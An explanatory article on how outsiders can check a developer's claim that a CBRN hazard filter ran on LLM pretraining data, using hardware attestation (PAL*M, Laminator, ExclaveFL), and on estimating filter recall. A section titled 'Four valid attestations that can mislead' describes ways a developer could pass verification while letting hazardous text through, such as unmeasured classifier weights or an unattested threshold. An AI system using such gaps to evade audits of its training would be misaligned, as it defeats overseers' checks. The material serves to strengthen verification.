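# Attesting that a training-data filter ran and showing that the filter works

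## What a hazard filter is and what an attestation is

Large language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, when they are trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a corpus of up to trillions of tokens. Some of that text explains how to do dangerous things. Several AI developers report removing part of it before training, usually material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so that nobody can extract it from the model later. They do this with a hazard filter, a program that scores training documents for hazardous content and deletes those above a set score.

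In August 2025 OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has one sentence on data filtering: the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper from the same month, adds that the company roughly halved the weight of several biology-related datasets in the training mix.

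An outsider can doubt this statement for two reasons. First, the filter may never have run, or may have run on only part of the data. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who heads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, voiced this doubt about the large companies: "who knows if they do it". Second, the filter may have run on every document but worked badly, for example by missing half of the relevant papers or looking for the wrong ones.

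Each doubt concerns a different claim. The execution claim is that the stated filtering program $F$ ran on the stated input corpus $D$ and produced the stated output corpus $D'$. The efficacy claim is that $F$ removes the material that gives a model hazardous capabilities. Either can be true while the other is false. If $F$ deletes one document in a million at random, it can run as declared, but the efficacy claim is false. If $F$ is effective but an engineer forgot to run it on some of the files in $D$, the execution claim is false.

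Developers have so far disclosed little that outsiders can use to check either claim. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It does not define unsafe text, give a threshold, report test results or mention biological weapons. Anthropic has disclosed more about an experiment in which its researchers used a classifier to find and remove CBRN information from pretraining data. The filters whose parts are all public, however, come from academic and non-profit work.

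### How a developer builds a hazard filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter in *Deep Ignorance* and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without it. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, released its filtering code, data and models. Its pipeline has the parts that any hazard filter of this type needs, in a fixed order: criteria, labelled examples, a classifier, a threshold and removal.

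Someone has to set hazard criteria, which define what counts as hazardous, before anyone can label a document. O'Brien and colleagues targeted "biothreat proxy knowledge" rather than weapons instructions themselves. Such knowledge is close to what a weapon-maker would need but is not itself dangerous to publish. They took the idea from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024 as a public multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has about 1,200 questions by subject-matter experts, on topics such as dual-use virology, reverse genetics and viral vectors.

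Working with a proxy let the researchers be fairly open about their data and results, since the knowledge in question is not unsafe in itself, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. But WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge and, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, does not directly measure whether a model can help anyone build a weapon. Developers still use it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, on an April 2026 model, lists WMDP-Bio among its tests of "conceptual dual-use knowledge", separately from its tests of high-risk workflows.

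The pipeline also uses labelled examples from WMDP, which supplies two sets of scientific papers alongside its questions: 24,453 that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. The first set includes papers that the question-writers worked from. So the pipeline's criteria are partly written down, in WMDP's list of topics and the researchers' instructions to a labelling model, and partly implicit in how other people had already sorted the papers.

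A pretraining corpus is very different from a collection of journal articles, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained only on papers would fail to recognise the same knowledge in a lecture transcript or a news story. To prevent this, they had a small language model rewrite each proxy paper as a lecture, an exam or an article. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 ordinary web documents, and they added texts on other subjects, such as law and economics, as examples of what to keep. This gave 198,184 labelled documents for training the classifier, about 30,000 for tuning it and another 30,000 for testing it. They kept all rewrites of a paper in the same set as the original so that the classifier wouldn't be tested on rewritten versions of documents it had already seen.

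The classifier itself works in two stages, a cheap one and a careful one.

The first stage is a blocklist. The researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to extract distinctive scientific terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then prompted it again to confirm that each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. To exclude general biology vocabulary, they kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms. Checking a document against it takes only string lookups on ordinary processors. Documents with fewer than two blocklist terms, which are the majority, go straight into the training corpus.

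A document with two or more terms goes to the second stage, a classifier made by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large on the labelled examples. ModernBERT is a small language model, used here to score text by estimating the probability that it contains proxy knowledge. It can read about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the program splits a longer document into chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores high.

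What counts as "high" is the threshold, a number that the builders choose. If $b(x)$ is the number of blocklist terms in document $x$, $s(x)$ the highest score of any of its chunks, and $\tau$ the threshold, then the two-stage filter removes $x$ exactly when

$$b(x) \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad s(x) > \tau .$$

Lower $\tau$ and the filter removes more; raise it and more gets through. The classifier has the same weights either way.

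Removing documents involves choices of its own. The pretraining corpus of O'Brien and colleagues was an English web dataset of 409,935,485 documents, about 500 billion tokens. A shorter final phase, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific text. For their two main filtered models, the researchers used only the blocklist on the pretraining corpus, deleting every document that contained at least two blocklist terms. For the "strong filter" model, they filtered the annealing data the same way. For the "weak filter" model, they applied both stages, the blocklist and then the classifier, to the annealing data. They also replaced the documents deleted for the weak filter model with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. An appendix covers a further set of models for which they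 applied both stages to both corpora.

To be checkable, an execution claim has to specify the program, its settings and the exact data. For example, "We used a blocklist and a ModernBERT classifier" would be true of the weak-filter model's annealing data but false of the other 500 billion tokens.

### Counting a filter's errors

A filter either keeps or removes each document, and each document either is or is not hazardous under the criteria, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and assume a corpus of 10,000 documents, of which 100 are hazardous.

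| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 320 (false positives) | 9,580 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes: 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of removed documents that really are hazardous: 80 of 400, or 20%. F1 combines the two into one figure, their harmonic mean,

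$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.32 ,$$

which stays low whenever either of them is low. F1 treats the two as equally important, and for a hazard filter they may well not be. A false positive costs the model some harmless biology. A false negative leaves hazardous text in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately leaned towards removing too much, in order to keep false negatives down.

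Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless here. Because 99% of the documents are harmless, a filter that removes nothing has an accuracy of 99%, higher than the 96.6% of the filter in the table.

In the two-stage design, the classifier receives only the documents that the blocklist flags, so it can keep harmless documents from being removed but cannot catch hazardous ones that the blocklist missed. The pipeline's recall therefore cannot exceed the blocklist's. Adding the classifier improves precision but may reduce recall.

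Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Precision can be estimated by reading a sample of the removed documents. Recall depends on how many hazardous documents the filter kept, and 400 million web pages are too many to read. Builders instead estimate recall on labelled test documents, and much of the dispute over efficacy is about how well those estimates carry over to a real corpus. Even a perfect recall figure describes only documents, so it does not establish the efficacy claim, which is about what a model can do after training.

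### How remote attestation works

For an open project, anyone with enough computing power can check the claim that the filter ran by rerunning the published code on the published corpus and comparing the results. Commercial developers do not publish their corpora, which EleutherAI attributes to competition and fear of copyright suits. Attestation lets a developer give outsiders evidence about a filtering run without handing over the data.

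The prover is the developer, who makes the claim, and the verifier is whoever wants to check it, such as a regulator, an auditor or a customer. The run takes place on machines that the prover controls, so the prover can edit a record such as a log file, which therefore proves very little. Remote attestation moves the record-keeping into a part of the machine that the prover cannot tamper with from outside.

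A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated region of a machine that can sign statements about the code running inside it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists versions from Intel, AMD and Arm. RAND also uses "attestation" for many other kinds of assurance, such as those about a model's fairness or performance. In the hardware sense, the word means only signed evidence of which program ran, on which inputs and with which outputs. Newer TEEs can enclose a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so a developer doesn't have to rewrite its software to use one. Some graphics processors now support the same protection, which helps when a filter's second stage is a neural network.

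Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, designed and built a system of this kind for large language models, on Intel processors and Nvidia H100 graphics processors. They assume that an adversary controls the host machine, its disks included, and they place their trust in the processor and graphics hardware. Their design covers transformations of datasets, and filtering is one such transformation. For a hazard filter the steps would be these:

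1. The developer loads the filtering program into the TEE, along with its blocklist, classifier weights and threshold. The TEE computes a hash of what it has loaded. A hash is a short string calculated from a file in such a way that any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same one. The hash of the program and its files is the measurement.
2. The program reads the corpus, and the TEE hashes what it reads. This second hash acts as a commitment: it fixes the corpus without revealing it, so that nobody can quietly swap in another one later.
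3. The program runs, and the TEE hashes the documents that remain.
4. The hardware puts the measurement and both commitments into one report and signs it, with a key that only the attestation mechanism can use. The signed report is called a quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the measurement with a reference value, which is a measurement that a party it trusts has approved in advance. It also compares the two commitments with the ones that the developer has declared for its corpus before and after filtering.

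Step 2 is difficult in practice because a training corpus does not fit into protected memory. The program has to fetch it piece by piece from an ordinary disk, where the adversary could alter it at any time. Chantasantitam and colleagues address this by hashing each record as it enters the TEE and combining the hashes with a function whose output does not depend on their order.

In the classic form of the protocol, the verifier sends a challenge and waits for the reply. Waiting would be awkward for a long job such as the full filtering run of O'Brien and colleagues, which took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore let a third party, the initiator, request the run and keep the quote so that a verifier can examine it later. If all the checks succeed, the verifier has good evidence for the execution claim, as far as it trusts the hardware, but it can't tell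 from the quote how many hazardous documents the filter missed.

A zero-knowledge proof can serve the same purpose without trusted hardware. It is a cryptographic method by which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It requires far more computation than trusted hardware does. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates the overhead of trusted execution environments as low and that of zero-knowledge proofs as moderate to high, and lists the heavy computation needed to generate proofs among the main obstacles to their use.

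## What an attestation proves about a filtering run

The quote from a filtering run contains three short strings: the measurement $m$ of the program $F$, a commitment $c_{\text{in}}$ to the input corpus $D$ and a commitment $c_{\text{out}}$ to the output corpus $D'$. If the signature checks out, the verifier can conclude that at least one run took place in which

$$F(D) = D', \qquad \mu(F) = m, \qquad C(D) = c_{\text{in}}, \qquad C(D') = c_{\text{out}} .$$

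Here $\mu$ is the hash function that the hardware applies to a program when loading it, and $C$ turns a corpus into a commitment. The verifier may never see $F$, $D$ or $D'$, only the three strings.

A commitment should fix the corpus and reveal nothing about it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) calls these properties binding and hiding. The formula depends on binding. A plain hash only partly hides the corpus, because anyone with a copy of a public dataset can hash it and check whether the hashes match. Mixing a random value into the hash prevents this.

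The formula does not refer to hazardous documents. The measurement identifies $F$ but does not describe it, so to learn what $F$ does, a verifier has to read its source code and recompute the hash, or rely on someone who has. The attestation also does not show that $D$ contains everything the developer collected, or that the developer trained on $D'$. The formula covers "at least one run", so a developer can run $F$ several times on different inputs and publish whichever quote it prefers.

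### How PAL\*M produces the evidence

PAL\*M (Chantasantitam et al.) runs the filter inside TDX, an Intel TEE that encloses a whole virtual machine. When the host starts the machine, a trusted component called the TDX module hashes the machine's image, and this hash serves as $m$.

When the job finishes, PAL\*M combines the name of the operation, a challenge value from whoever requested the run, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. The processor attaches the hash of the image and computes an authentication code over everything, using a key that no software can read. The untrusted host passes the result to a separate protected program, the quoting enclave, which recomputes the code and signs only if it matches. It won't match if the host has altered anything. The challenge is normally a timestamp, since the verifier isn't present to send a random value.

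A filter's classifier will usually run on a graphics processor. Nvidia's H100 issues its own token describing its driver, firmware and configuration, and PAL\*M includes the token in the evidence. The virtual machine and the H100 also exchange keys at the start, which stops the host from substituting an ordinary card.

Training programs read a corpus from disk in random order, which is why PAL\*M combines the hashes of the records with a function that ignores order. This function, an incremental multiset hash, converts every record to a number and multiplies the numbers together. If $M$ is the collection of records, $M_b$ the number of times record $b$ occurs in it and $h$ the function that converts a record to a number, then

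$$\mathrm{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b} h(b)^{M_b} ,$$

where the multiplication is modulo a large prime. Suppose that the prime is 11 and that three records convert to 3, 5 and 4. Their product is 60, which leaves 5 when divided by 11, in whatever order the program reads them. If an attacker replaces the second record with one that converts to 7, the product is 84 and the result is 7. PAL\*M's real prime has 2,048 bits, so an attacker cannot feasibly find a substitute that gives the same result. PAL\*M also attaches each record's position to it before hashing, so that swapping two records changes the outcome.

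The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. This suits a filter, but a two-stage filter would have to keep the documents its blocklist flagged in protected memory. If it reread them from disk, it would multiply them in twice and produce the wrong commitment.

Filtering falls under what PAL\*M calls preprocessing. The attested property is $D_{\text{pre}} = \mathrm{PreProc}(D)$, and the evidence is a hash of each dataset, plus the H100's token if the job used an H100.

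Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches exhaustively for attacks on a protocol and proves when there are none. They modelled four variants, with the data in memory or on disk and the outputs public or private. They proved, among other things, that whenever a verifier accepts a quote, the output is the result of applying the named operation to the stated input. For data on disk, they proved one step by hand, namely that matching multiset hashes imply matching data. The model represents the operation as an abstract function, `runOp`, without specifying what it does, so the proof holds whether the filter removes hazardous documents perfectly or deletes documents at random.

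The headline figure for how much attestation slows a run is under 11% for "common operations", meaning training, fine-tuning, quantisation (storing a model's weights at lower precision), evaluation and chat sessions, although two of the measurements are slightly higher, at 11.24% and 11.39%. That list doesn't include preprocessing, which Chantasantitam and colleagues tested on a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of novels. With the data in protected memory, the run took 237.7 seconds with attestation and 236.7 without, an overhead of 0.44%. With the data on disk, it took 378.6 seconds with attestation and 236.1 without, which is 60% longer. The researchers report this overhead as 37.64% because they divide the added time by the length of the attested run.

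Hashing one record from disk takes about 2.6 milliseconds, regardless of what the program then does with it. Preprocessing needed only about 4.1 milliseconds per record, against roughly 200 to 380 for fine-tuning. A blocklist lookup is also fast, so hashing would add proportionally much more time to that stage of a hazard filter than to the classifier stage. Hashing the 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus of O'Brien and colleagues would take one processor core about 12 days, or 100 cores about three hours, and hashing the output would take additional time. The developer would do this only once, because the same proof serves every later use of the filtered corpus. The extra computation does not look like a serious obstacle, given that the filtering itself occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half.

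To rely on the evidence, a verifier has to assume that Intel's processor and TDX module and Nvidia's H100 work as documented, and that the signing keys have stayed secret. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave side channels, such as leaks through the timing of a computation, to other defences. PAL\*M's threat model also excludes physical attacks on the hardware, which is a limitation when the developer being checked has the machines in its own building.

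### Who vouches for the program

In ordinary remote attestation, the verifier knows which program to expect and compares the reported measurement with the expected one. In property attestation, the verifier wants to know whether the program has some property, such as meeting a regulator's standard, and may not know or care which program it is. A trusted authority examines programs and publishes the measurements of those that qualify, and the verifier uses these as reference values.

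Any judgement about a hazard filter's quality comes from whoever compiles the list of reference values. Suppose one authority tests a filter on labelled documents, finds that it removes 80% of the hazardous ones and publishes the filter's measurement. A second authority publishes the measurement of another filter after checking only that the program doesn't leak data. The hardware signs quotes for both filters in the same way. A verifier who doesn't know what each authority checked could easily assume that the second filter had also been tested on hazardous documents, so a reference value is of little use without a statement of what the authority tested, on which data and with what result. PAL\*M's verifier gets reference values for the underlying platform from Intel and Nvidia, but neither company's list would cover a developer's filter, so somebody else would have to examine it.

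*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of PAL\*M, makes this division of labour explicit. It was designed to make model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's training and performance, verifiable. Each attestation has a standard form with inputs, a computation, outputs and an assertion about how these are related. The verifier holds a table that pairs the measurement of each protected program with the kinds of statement that program may make. A program certified to report a model's accuracy cannot also attest to the make-up of a dataset. People outside the hardware decide on the pairings, which are written into the verifier's code in the prototype.

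Laminator added at most 2.05% to the time to compute statistics about a dataset, and about 0.3% or less to training time. It runs on Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program, and the whole computation must run inside SGX, without a graphics processor. The largest model Duddu and colleagues trained had 14.7 million parameters. PAL\*M extends the approach to graphics processors and to datasets that stay on disk.

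Duddu and colleagues write that attestation guarantees "the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that a model reveals little about any one person in its data. An attestation can confirm that the developer used the method, but not that the code implements it correctly. The same limit applies to a hazard filter. If a bug made the program score only the first hundred words of each document, its measurement would still be stable and its quotes would all verify.

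### Evidence from launch and evidence from the run

Many attestation systems measure a program only when it starts. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) argues that this proves too little about training. The paper's system, which Chantasantitam and colleagues call VerifiableFL, is for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Any of them could secretly skip an agreed step, such as cleaning its dataset, to save money or influence the model.

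At launch, the hardware hashes the contents of protected memory, which usually don't yet include the dataset. A launch-time quote therefore establishes $\mu(F) = m$ but not $c_{\text{in}}$ or $c_{\text{out}}$, so the right filter could have started, processed one file and stopped. To learn more, an auditor would have to rerun the whole job and compare the results.

Guo and colleagues instead produce a signed record after every transformation of the data, containing hashes of the inputs, the code and the outputs. They say each record proves that at least one run of the code carried out the stated transformation. An auditor links the records by matching the outputs of one to the inputs of another, which produces a graph of the whole training process. A missing step appears as a gap in the graph. PAL\*M's quotes are the same kind of run-time evidence, because PAL\*M adds the hashes of inputs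 and outputs after the job has run.

Launch-time schemes also often give the program a secret key at the start and then treat every message sent with that key as coming from the approved program. An operator who extracts the key through a side channel can then send its own messages as if they came from that program. Guo and colleagues therefore designed an execution environment, the exclave, that stays trustworthy even if its operator reads everything inside it. The only secret is the signing key, which a separate security processor holds. To support exclaves, AMD's chips would need small firmware changes that the researchers couldn't make, so their prototype imitates the security processor in software and gives somewhat weaker protection.

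In one test, Guo and colleagues ran an attested text filter. A 38-million-parameter classifier searched each participant's training data, taken from Wikipedia, for toxic or abusive content and removed what it found. This took 257 seconds per participant and added 2% to the time for training a small language model. They cite the running time as evidence that attested filtering is practical. No record in the graph depends on how much abusive text the classifier missed.

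### Four valid attestations that can mislead

Suppose a developer declares the two-stage filter from O'Brien and colleagues, a blocklist followed by a classifier with threshold $\tau$, and shows a genuine run-time quote for it. Hazardous text can still reach the model in several ways.

One way is to leave the classifier's weights outside the measurement. Gramine, the software that Laminator uses to run ordinary programs inside SGX, makes this easy to do by accident. A developer marks each file that the program may open as either "trusted", which adds its hash to the measurement, or "allowed", which leaves it unchecked. If the weights are marked "allowed", somebody can replace the trained classifier with one that gives every document a score of zero without changing $m$. An empty blocklist has the same effect, since no document would then contain two listed terms. The attestation is still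 valid because the program with measurement $m$ did run, but that program applies whatever classifier it finds. The verifier must require either that the measured image contain the weights and the blocklist or that the quote include a hash of each. In the second case, the verifier also needs reference values for those hashes.

The threshold raises a similar problem if the operator passes it in when the program starts. PAL\*M's definitions for training and fine-tuning include a hash of the configuration among the attested inputs. Its definition for preprocessing lists only the dataset. A filter built strictly to that definition could run with $\tau$ at 0.5 or at 0.9999, and the quote would have no field to tell the two apart, although the setting decides how much the classifier removes. Again the attestation is valid. The verifier must demand that the threshold be fixed in the measured code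 or that the quote cover it, which means attesting a longer statement:

$$F(D;\, w, \tau) = D', \qquad C(w) = c_w, \qquad C(\tau) = c_\tau ,$$

where $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and the blocklist, and the earlier conditions on $F$, $D$ and $D'$ still apply. PAL\*M's design allows for this, since a developer can add a script that measures something new. For the threshold, a plain hash would hide very little, because anyone could try the likely values until one matched. It is simpler to print the number in the quote.

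A developer can also run the filter correctly and then add documents. The quote for the filtering run remains valid, since it describes how $D$ became $D'$, but the developer has trained the model on something else. To rule this out, the verifier needs a second attestation, of the training run, whose input commitment equals $c_{\text{out}}$. Guo and colleagues have their auditor make this comparison, which also exposes a developer who skipped the filter, or who ran it several times and trained on an output other than the one it declared. Balan and colleagues extend the requirement to whole pipelines, where the evidence must show that each process's input is the previous process's output.

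For a large language model, that chain is long. After filtering, a developer tokenises the text, mixes in other sources and shuffles the result. Each step changes the data and therefore the commitment, so each needs its own quote. A change in how the system computes the hash also needs one, and PAL\*M has an operation to show that an ordinary hash and a multiset hash belong to the same dataset. The chain must also cover separate training phases, such as the annealing phase of O'Brien and colleagues. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that existing pipelines could not be fully verified at the stage where developers turn raw data into a training set.

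The final link, from the finished dataset to the model, is weaker still. The largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch under attestation was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a single H100. Developers train their leading models on many machines. Attesting such a run raises problems that PAL\*M leaves to future work, such as what to do when some machines are compromised. Until someone solves them, a verifier of a frontier model might get good evidence that a filtered corpus exists but would have to take the developer's word that the model trained on it and nothing else.

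Finally, the declared filter may remove nothing. If $F$ returns its input unchanged, then $c_{\text{out}} = c_{\text{in}}$, provided that both use the same kind of hash, and a verifier who compares them will notice. But a filter can avoid this by deleting a single document, because any change to the data produces an unrelated hash. The two commitments therefore don't show how much the filter removed. The verifier can demand an attested count of the documents before and after. PAL\*M can already attest simple statistics, such as word frequencies, and a count would be no harder. The count would expose a filter that removes little or nothing, but not one that deletes 5% of the corpus at random.

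More hashing cannot help in this case, because the attested claim, that the developer's declared program ran on the whole corpus, is true. The verifier needs evidence about the program itself, either from reading the code and examining the classifier or from the results of a test on documents known to be hazardous. Those results could also be attested.

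## How much hazardous text a filter catches

Nobody can label every document in a real corpus, so testers estimate a hazard filter's recall in one of two ways. They can run the filter on a held-out hazardous set (labelled hazardous documents that the filter's builders have not used) and count how many it removes. Or they can ask experts to look for hazardous documents in a random sample of those the filter kept. Lawyers call this second method an elusion test and use it to check whether a search has missed evidence.

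A held-out set gives recall directly, but only for the documents in the set. An elusion test examines the corpus itself, but it gives the elusion rate, the share of kept documents that are hazardous. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define it in terms of false negatives ($FN$) and true negatives ($TN$):

$$\text{elusion} = \frac{FN}{FN + TN} .$$

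To calculate recall from elusion, a tester also needs $TP$, the number of hazardous documents that the filter removed, and can estimate it by reading a sample of the removed documents. In the invented corpus of 10,000 documents, the filter kept 9,600, of which 20 were hazardous, so elusion was 0.21%. The filter removed 80 hazardous documents, so its recall was only 80% despite the low elusion.

### A blocklist that caught 98% of its test papers

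O'Brien and colleagues used held-out documents to test their blocklist, the first stage of their filter. The test set had 30,330 documents:

| Source | Proxy knowledge | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents from WMDP's collections | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewritten documents | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

On the originals and rewrites, the blocklist had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. With the web documents added, recall was 98.21% and precision was 44.02%. O'Brien and colleagues call this recall near-perfect and think the filter likely removes the vast majority of proxy documents.

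The web documents don't support that conclusion, because the blocklist could not have missed any of them. The researchers had asked Llama to label only web documents that the blocklist had already flagged. The published figures confirm this. A recall of 98.02% on 9,782 originals and rewrites means the blocklist caught 9,588 and missed 194. Adding 1,027 web documents, all of them caught, gives 10,615 out of 10,809, or 98.21%, with the same 194 misses. Recall rose slightly only because of how the researchers chose the documents. Precision fell for the same reason, since all 6,637 harmless web documents had to count as false positives.

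These labelled web documents are useful for training and testing the second-stage classifier, but they all contain at least two blocklist terms, so they provide no information about hazardous web text with fewer. O'Brien and colleagues report that 91.58% of the pretraining documents, or about 375 million, had fewer than two.

The remaining examples are the papers and their rewrites. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their labelled data are "almost entirely made up of scientific papers". The rewrites add some variety, but three rewrites of one paper are not three independent examples, because they cover the same findings and probably keep many of the same technical terms. A blocklist that catches the paper will therefore usually catch its rewrites.

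The 9,782 proxy documents in this part of the test therefore come from only about 2,444 papers. If all 9,782 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 97.7% to 98.3%. If the rewrites added no information, it would run from about 97.5% to 98.6%. Even the second interval is narrow, so the number of test documents matters less than where they came from. The test papers come from the same collection as the 15,231 papers that supplied the blocklist's terms.

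The scores also describe only the blocklist. If a filter removes only documents that both of its stages flag, its recall is the recall of the first stage multiplied by the recall of the second on the hazardous documents that the first flags. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) criticises vendors of legal search software for ignoring this. In its example, a keyword search with 70% recall, a software tool with 80% and a manual review with 75% together find only 42% of the relevant documents. If a blocklist had 98% recall and a hazard classifier caught 90% of the hazardous documents that reached it, the whole filter would have 88% recall.

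### What the misses add up to

O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus contains 410 million documents. If 1 in 10,000 were hazardous, there would be about 41,000 hazardous documents. A filter with 98% recall would leave about 820 of them in the training data, and one with 80% recall would leave about 8,200.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and a higher figure would mean more misses. Proxy knowledge is probably far more common than that. Across the training, tuning and test data, Llama classified about 75,000 flagged web documents and labelled 8,538 of them (11.4%) as containing proxy knowledge. If those 75,000 were typical of the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the blocklist flagged, then the blocklist flagged nearly four million documents containing proxy knowledge, about 1% of the corpus. At 98% recall, it would have missed about 80,000 more.

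### How many test documents a recall claim needs

Suppose a tester runs the filter on $n$ hazardous documents, drawn independently, and it catches every one. If the filter's true recall is $R$, the probability of this result is $R^n$. The tester can claim recall of at least $R$ with 95% confidence once that probability is no more than 5%:

$$R^n \le 0.05 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R} .$$

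For $R = 0.98$ the right-hand side is 148.3, so the tester needs 149 documents. For $R = 0.8$ the answer is 14, and Lewis and colleagues likewise calculate that finding 14 out of 14 relevant documents supports a recall of at least 80.7%. A single miss raises the number considerably:

| Recall to be shown, at 95% confidence | Test documents if none missed | Test documents if one missed |
|---|---|---|
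| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A filter needs considerably higher recall than the claimed figure to have a good chance of passing. A filter with exactly 98% recall would catch all 149 documents in only 5% of tests, and one with 99.5% recall would do so in 47%. A tester who expects a few misses should therefore plan a larger test from the start.

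Even so, these numbers are small. It is harder to meet the condition that the documents be independent random draws from all the hazardous documents in the corpus. The tester would need a list of those documents, and anyone who had the list could simply delete them. In practice, testers use whatever hazardous documents they can find, such as WMDP's papers, which O'Brien and colleagues used.

### When the test documents differ from the corpus

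A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for drawing it from an unrepresentative source. Suppose that 60% of the hazardous documents in a corpus are scientific papers and 40% are informal web pages, and that the filter catches 98% of the papers but only half of the web pages. Its recall is $0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.5$, or about 79%. A tester who uses only papers will measure a recall close to 98%, and adding more papers will narrow the interval around 98% without moving it closer to 79%.

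Lawyers have overestimated how much their keyword searches catch. Roitblat (2007), in *The Sedona Conference Journal*, recounts a study by Blair and Maron of a lawsuit over a computerised train that failed to stop at the end of the line in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lawyers, working with experienced search specialists, searched about 40,000 documents and believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found about 20%. People on the railway's side had called the event "the unfortunate incident", people on the victims' side an "accident" or a "disaster", and others a "problem" or a "difficulty". For one issue the lawyers had settled on three search terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more. They also spent 40 hours tracing the different names for a single suspect part, and ran out of time while there were still more to find.

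A blocklist of 6,178 terms is much harder to evade than three keywords, so its recall is unlikely to drop to 20%, but it can miss text for the same reason. Its terms come from the vocabulary of journal articles, and a page that describes the same procedure in plainer words may contain only one of them, or none. A test on journal articles would not reveal these misses.

Grossman and Cormack go further, arguing that recall is suited to comparing methods, not to certifying that a particular search succeeded. If two methods are tested on the same documents with the same labels, the one with higher recall is better at that task, even if neither figure would hold elsewhere. By that standard, the blocklist's 98.02% would be a good basis for choosing between it and another blocklist tested on the same papers, but a weaker one for estimating how much proxy knowledge remains in 375 million web pages.

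### Searching what the filter kept

An elusion test avoids the mismatch by sampling from the corpus itself. According to a court-appointed special master quoted by the law firm Sidley, the party that searched its files reviews a random sample of the "null set", the documents that matched no search term and those that its reviewers had judged irrelevant. A decision published by FindLaw reports one such test, from a dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL. The null set had 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 contained two that Deal Genius should have handed over. This suggests about 490 misses in the null set, but with only two found in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,800.

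Samples of about 2,400 documents are conventional in legal work. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and remarks on the field's "odd fixation" with the number. That margin is far too coarse for a hazard filter. If 1 document in 10,000 is hazardous, even a filter that removes nothing has an elusion rate of only 0.01%, and a sample of 2,399 documents from its output would contain no hazardous documents 79% of the time.

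The rates to be told apart are tiny. With about 375 million documents kept, 820 misses is an elusion rate of 2.2 per million and 8,200 misses is 22 per million. To show that the rate is below one per million, by simple random sampling and with no hazardous document found, the tester needs a sample of size $n$ such that

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \le 0.05 ,$$

which gives $n \approx 3{,}000{,}000$. At a minute per document, reading them would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 28 years of full-time work for one expert. The result would still allow for up to 375 hazardous documents in the training data.

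A less ambitious test is more feasible. Under the same assumption of 1 in 10,000, finding no hazardous documents in a sample of about 137,000 would rule out an elusion rate of 22 per million or more, and therefore a recall of 80% or less. A filter with 98% recall would pass this test about three times in four. Reading the sample would still take one person more than a year, and converting the elusion rate to recall requires knowing roughly how many hazardous documents the corpus contained before filtering.

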